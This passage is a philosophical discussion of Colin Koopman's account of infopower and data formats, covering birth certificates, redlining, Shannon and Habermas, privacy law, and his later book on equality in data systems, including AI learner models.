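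This answer is sound in principle, but the article Koopman cites in support, on birth certificates, backs only half of it. The article shows in detail that biopower and sovereign power were at work in American registration, so he did not simply assume that those two concepts apply. It isn't meant to show where they fail. The evidence for that is in the book's histories, and it is stronger for some documents than for others.

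### The "data episteme"

Koopman also makes a claim about knowledge, which D'Cruz finds much less convincing than the account of power. "Episteme" is Foucault's word for the conditions that determine which statements people in a given period can take seriously as true or false. In *The Order of Things*, for example, Foucault described Renaissance scholars who used resemblance as a guide to nature. They could treat a walnut's resemblance to a brain as a reason to expect it to help with headaches. A modern doctor would not see this as even a weak argument.

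Koopman says people now live under a "data episteme", in which information is a sufficient premise for other information and the need for more data is "the spawn of data itself". Erlenbusch-Anderson illustrates the idea with the Social Security number. To get one, a person must produce a birth certificate or passport, and those require other documents.

D'Cruz accepts that data have gained great authority but objects that shaping how people produce knowledge is a much smaller change than altering what can count as knowledge. Foucault also insisted that a culture has "always only one episteme" at a time, so a new one would have to replace the whole modern framework. D'Cruz doubts that Koopman means anything so strong and suspects that he is using "episteme" loosely.

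In Verna Cassagne's case, the Louisiana courts preferred documents about her race to the testimony of people who knew her. This changed which evidence carried more weight, but the judges still understood the testimony and could have believed it. Personality testing looks like a stronger example for Koopman, though the practice of measuring first and understanding later did not begin there. Hasberg quotes Gordon Allport's confidence that psychologists could obtain "reliable quantitative results" before they understood what they were measuring, but scientists had already used thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat.

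Koopman does not answer D'Cruz directly, but in his reply to Smith at Syndicate he says that philosophers should not presume that one epistemic formation fills a whole field. If that is right, he can reject Foucault's rule that there is only one episteme at a time. But the data episteme then becomes one way of reasoning among several, and he would have to show its influence field by field. This claim would be more believable, though "episteme" would be a misleading name for what it describes.

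The philosopher Patrick Gamez, by contrast, thinks that digital conditions have brought a new episteme and a new kind of subject, but that present-day digital capitalism is still continuous with biopolitics as Foucault understood it. So it is possible to accept Koopman's claim about power without his claim about the episteme, or the reverse.

### If infopower were only a technique

If the sceptic is right that formats are only tools of law, discipline and public health, most of Koopman's history is still true. The FHA still refused the mortgages, and people may still have come to understand themselves through test scores.

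If a format were only a tool, Koopman would have no reason to criticise it separately from the aims of its users. People who objected to its effects should then look to the user's purpose, and would have little more to discuss if that purpose was good. But categories often end up serving purposes other than those first given for collecting them. The Census Bureau promoted the standard birth certificate, which asked about race, for demographic, sanitary and legal uses. In the Cassagne case, the race recorded on a birth certificate helped a court to annul a marriage. A critic who examined only each user's aims might approve of the Bureau and condemn the court. She could easily miss that the race field itself connected the two, and that removing it early on would have made the later use harder. She would also have trouble assessing the social media profile, whose format limits how people can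 present themselves even when no law compels them and nobody is drilling them or managing their health.

Hasberg's comparison points to a middle position. The anthropologist Dominic Boyer, writing about wind farms in Mexico, uses the word "energopower" as a lens for seeing how fuel and electricity contribute to political power, without claiming that it is a separate form of power. Koopman could treat infopower in the same way and keep nearly all of his practical advice, since the word would still lead people to look at the blanks on a form. But he would have to give up the stronger claim that the design of forms would remain a political problem even if good laws, humane institutions and sound public health were all in place.

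## Why does it matter that data politics is older than the computer?

Koopman's histories of birth certificates, personality tests and mortgages all end by 1937. He thinks a history that begins in 1948, when many historians of new media start the information age, misses the political question. In that year Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", and the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines. Koopman argues that both men already took data for granted. Starting with them implies that the politics of data arrived with electronics, and that anyone who wants to change it should probably start with the machines.

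### What Shannon and Wiener assumed

Koopman argues that "information theory" is a misleading name, since Shannon and Wiener were working on communication. Shannon described his fundamental problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. In 1956 he warned against stretching the theory far beyond engineering. Wiener treated information as the content of what people and machines exchange.

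Shannon measured the information in a message by the range of messages the sender could have chosen. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so a box on a form with two equally likely answers carries one bit, a box with three carries about 1.58, and a box with only one possible answer carries none. The housing survey behind redlining gave enumerators three options for a household's race. A box with three options for building material would carry as much information, if all the answers were equally likely. Shannon designed the theory for engineers, who don't need to know which box the answers came from, or who decided on three options, to transmit them. Koopman's history is about the people who chose the options before there were any answers to send.

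Koopman concludes that Shannon and Wiener consolidated decades of existing practice. This is convincing as a point about logic, because a theory of sending messages presupposes messages to send, but less convincing as a point about causes. Shannon worked for a telephone company and built on earlier research into telegraph signals, so he would have had to work out how to send messages even if states had never registered births.

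Koopman makes a similar complaint about two later theorists of power. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued in 1990 that the discipline of closed institutions such as factories and prisons was giving way to "control", which uses codes and passwords to continually grant or refuse people access. Bernard Harcourt, in *Exposed* (2015), described an "expository power" that draws people into eagerly revealing themselves online. In the Syndicate symposium, Erlenbusch-Anderson reports that Koopman sees a "tendency to disregard the past" in Deleuze and thinks Harcourt pays too little attention to what made digital exposure possible. Koopman accepts that their concepts may be useful but wants to place them in a longer history.

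This charge refutes neither of them, since a concept can describe the present well without any history, but it does show that they leave something unexplained. A barrier can reject a traveller's card only if somebody has already opened a file on her and decided what it should contain. The difference also affects what one might advise. A reader of Harcourt might decide to reveal less on social media, but someone who leaves half a profile blank still has a profile, with the same headings as everyone else's.

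### Why not start earlier?

The history of data politics may start before 1913, not just before 1948. *Data Empire* (2026), a book by the digital humanities professor Roopika Risam, begins with Ice Age cave markings, according to Dartmouth's *In 'Data Empire,' Roopika Risam Traces Data's Grip on Power* (2026). In *The Story of Data Is the Story of Empire*, a summary of the book, Risam argues that data are among humanity's oldest technologies. Her example is Kushim, an accountant who recorded barley deliveries on a clay tablet in Mesopotamia nearly five thousand years ago and is the first named person in recorded history.

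Koopman can answer that, by his threshold, information becomes a power of its own only once officials can expect everyone to have it. Kushim's tablet kept track of barley. Risam herself discovered in 2021 that the Social Security Administration had no record of her American citizenship, which she had acquired at 16. According to Dartmouth, she had worked and travelled for years without trouble. But the mistake could have caused her serious difficulty with any official who relied on her file, a problem hardly anyone in Mesopotamia could have had.

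Koopman mentions two early plans that were never carried out, Bentham's tattoo and the universal identity cards that the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte proposed in 1796. Both show that the idea is old, but they don't meet Koopman's threshold, because nobody had to live with them, so they don't change his date.

Smith raises a harder case in the Syndicate symposium. Long before paper, communities marked identity on the body with circumcision, scars and tattoos, and he asks whether such marks are any less a form of infopower than marks on a form. A community that circumcises every boy has made the mark universal among its men, so the threshold of universality alone does not exclude it. Koopman's reply takes up other points, but he could have argued that fastening means speeding up as well as tying down. A scar ties someone to a category, but a stranger has to see the body to read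 it, whereas a clerk with a card index can sort thousands of people he will never meet. Koopman needs both speed and universality to defend a date in the twentieth century.

One of Risam's later examples is a bigger problem for Koopman's argument. British officials in colonial India recorded people's castes on bureaucratic forms, which fixed categories that had been fluid. This affected political representation and even how communities understood themselves. It began decades before 1913 and looks a lot like the process Koopman describes. He could reply that a census produces totals, while a birth certificate stays attached to one person for life. But that is a difference in how people are handled, and the Indian case seems to be at least as good evidence as his own examples that forms can change identities.

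Koopman's dates are best read as American ones. He acknowledges that American birth registration at first lagged behind Europe's, so some European countries probably crossed his threshold earlier. He concentrates on the United States because the internet and social media later came from there. The narrow period lets him follow a single form from the committee that drafted it to the offices that used it. By contrast, Business Standard's *An epic attempt at data gathering* (2026), a review of *Data Empire*, complains that the book's 341 pages only skim each era.

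Smith also suspects hindsight. He cites Jorge Luis Borges, who observed that certain older writers share a Kafkaesque quality that nobody could have noticed before Kafka. Perhaps the forms of the 1910s look "informational" only because we have computers. Koopman's chapter titles, listed in Foucault News (2019), give some reason for this suspicion because they use "informatics", a word that English speakers did not use until decades after 1937.

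Registrars had to find 90% of births, and employers turned away children without papers, whether or not we call this data politics. Hindsight matters more to Koopman's grouping of different occupations. In 1925, a midwife, a psychologist and a property valuator had no obvious reason to think they were doing the same kind of work. Koopman groups them because of what came later. That is legitimate in a history of the present, but it means he cannot assume that people at the time experienced a single change.

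### Harm without any failure of communication

Koopman's main reason for caring about the date is political. He thinks that many political theorists share Shannon's starting point, and so judge how people exchange information without asking how it got its shape. His chief example is Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher behind the communicative theory of democracy. For Habermas, a decision is legitimate if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion, under conditions that allow the "free processing" of information and reasons. Koopman's argument against him has four steps:

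1. Before anyone can communicate data, somebody has to decide what shape the data will take.
2. Such decisions can burden some people and benefit others.
3. They can do so even when the data circulate freely and nobody lies, conceals anything or misunderstands.
4. A theory that objects only to distorted communication therefore gives no grounds for objecting to these burdens.

Habermas could criticise a complaints form with no room for the complaint, because it obstructs discussion. But Koopman says that if a format harms people without obstructing discussion, a democracy run on Habermas's principles would keep reproducing it without recognising the harm. It might even welcome the format for supplying clear information.

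Koopman argues that data need not be communicable, since an abacus stores a number but cannot send it anywhere. He is replying to the objection that data are communicable by nature because whatever one machine can read, it can in principle pass to another. He also rejects the suggestion that an abacus communicates with whoever looks at it, because every visible object communicates in that sense and the word would no longer distinguish anything.

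The abacus shows that storing data is different from communicating them. But it is an odd example for Koopman to rely on, since birth certificates became powerful largely because offices passed them to one another. He also concedes too much when he says that theories of communication would suffice if the objection were correct. Even if all data can be communicated, communication might not be the only way they affect people.

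A better reply for Habermas is that citizens can deliberate about the formats themselves. The FHA's instruction to mark down mixed neighbourhoods fails his test for rules, even if the survey data circulated smoothly, because the Black families it affected would not have agreed to it in a free discussion. Koopman does not answer this reply, since he considers only whether Habermas could object to formats that distort communication. He also relies on deliberation himself when he tells Marchese, in *Your Data Is Diminishing Your Freedom*, that citizens can democratically debate whether a database should store people's race.

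A weaker version of the argument still holds. People have to notice a format before they can debate it, and the blanks on a birth certificate rarely come up for debate. They also have to debate it using data that earlier formats produced. A city deciding whether to delete race from its housing records, for example, would want to know whether lenders discriminate, which is hard to find out without records of race. Koopman has shown that theorists of deliberation neglect formats, but not that this neglect is unavoidable.

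### Changing the form

Privacy rules mostly apply after somebody has collected the data. When Koopman spoke to the Blog of the APA in 2019, American regulators were negotiating a multibillion-dollar fine for Facebook's privacy violations. He supported such measures, but pointed out that the company was worth $450 billion to $500 billion and that the violations had already happened. He called privacy a "downstream" issue, in contrast to the "upstream" work of deciding what to record about people.

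Koopman praised European law as well ahead of American law, and it has since come to regulate data formats more than his contrast between privacy and formats suggests. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. The court found that the company did not need this information to sell a ticket. A privacy rule can therefore also be a rule about formats if it limits what an organisation may ask.

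Koopman's favourite example is a gender menu. He told Marchese that algorithms feel intractable to most people, but anyone can see whether a menu offers only "male" and "female" and can think about what it should offer. The right options may differ between a primary school, a university and a hospital. He sees no reason governments could not regulate such choices, as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

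This is a sensible proposal, but one office can rarely change a form alone, because many offices share its format, which is what makes the format useful. If a clinic adds a third option to a menu and its insurer's database accepts only two, somebody at the clinic still has to convert the third into one of the others.

*How We Became Our Data* says little about who would do this work. In the Syndicate symposium, McCall quotes its call for a resistance of "occupation, contestation, and transformation" that works within infopower, since Koopman thinks opposing information altogether makes no sense. Forestal notes that the closing pages direct criticism mainly at experts, in places such as design labs, engineering firms and "somebody's mom's garage". Smith hopes for a fuller account in a later book, and wonders whether resistance would mean creating alternative formats, jamming existing ones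 or struggling against formatting itself.

Forestal objects that designers are only some of the people responsible. Volunteers from women's clubs carried out the birth registration tests, and aspiring estate agents learned racial appraisal from manuals that anyone could buy. University departments today compare students and job applicants using forms they did not design. She thinks people who use formats every day have to ask how they might resist them collectively.

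Koopman agrees and calls resistance the "least developed part" of his book. He hopes that attention to formats will make the problem more manageable, but admits that this shows only that change is possible.

Forestal is right that users have some power, but it is limited. Many people left the race field blank on nineteenth-century birth records, but this did not get the field removed. Users share responsibility for a form, but they have less of it than the people who can change the form.

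### *Data Equals*

In his next book, *Data Equals*, Koopman (2025) proposes that data systems should treat people as equals. This gives him a standard for judging formats, which *How We Became Our Data*, as a genealogy, did not offer. He applies it to examples ranging from paper records to artificial intelligence.

Koopman had already expressed part of this idea in his exchange with Forestal. She suggested that formats appeal to democratic citizens because they treat everyone alike, and that on social media no user's profile can rise above the rest. Koopman answered that a universal format can just as easily increase inequality, as the race codes behind redlining did. In his interview with Marchese, while he was writing *Data Equals*, he makes the more general point that inequality can develop wherever something is obligatory. He thinks public debate has concentrated on whether data systems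 restrict people's freedom and has neglected the inequality they can produce.

Koopman divides equal treatment into "equitable entry", which means that people come into the system on equal terms, and "fair processing", which means that an algorithm applies the same measure to everyone's data. Suppose a lender's software applies the same deposit rule to every applicant. A woman whose grandparents could not get a mortgage in 1938 may have inherited nothing to put towards a deposit, and the software will turn her down. Koopman told Marchese that it is not enough for a system to avoid making existing inequalities worse, and that a fuller approach would help to repair them. He also discusses groups who cannot get into the databases that confirm a right to work or to receive state assistance.

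His main case is educational software that uses artificial intelligence to choose lessons for each pupil. Such software relies on a "learner model", a set of recorded features that represents the pupil. Koopman examines which features the designers chose and what they left out, an approach he calls "format anatomy". In *Becoming Data Equals*, a review of the book, Botes (2026) highlights his finding that learner data represent each student as a separate unit. If two pupils solve a problem together, the software can update their individual scores but cannot record what they did jointly. In this respect a learner model resembles the birth certificate, which also gives each person a separate file with the same blanks.

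The software can also reproduce inequality over time. It uses past grades and test scores to choose a pupil's next work. A pupil from a poor school may get easier work, learn less from it and score low again, and the software then uses those scores as evidence about her. Correcting a biased calculation would not break this cycle if the scores accurately record what she has learned from unequal schooling.

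Koopman thinks schools can still use data, but he wants software that helps pupils learn together and records groups and their interactions as well as individuals. More generally, he recommends combining legal regulation, technical redesign and education. On regulation, he argues that the law actively protects the largest technology companies, through immunities and broad trade secrecy, rather than simply failing to reach them.

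Botes finds Koopman's diagnosis more persuasive than his programme. She thinks many classrooms will need both individual support and group work, so his contrast between technologies of "separation" and "collaboration" is too sharp for them. She also asks how anyone could tell an egalitarian system for group learning from familiar surveillance under a friendlier name, and finds few practical criteria in the book for doing so. This is a particular difficulty for Koopman's proposal because software that records how pupils work together has to observe who speaks, who helps and who stays silent, which reveals much more about them than a test score does.
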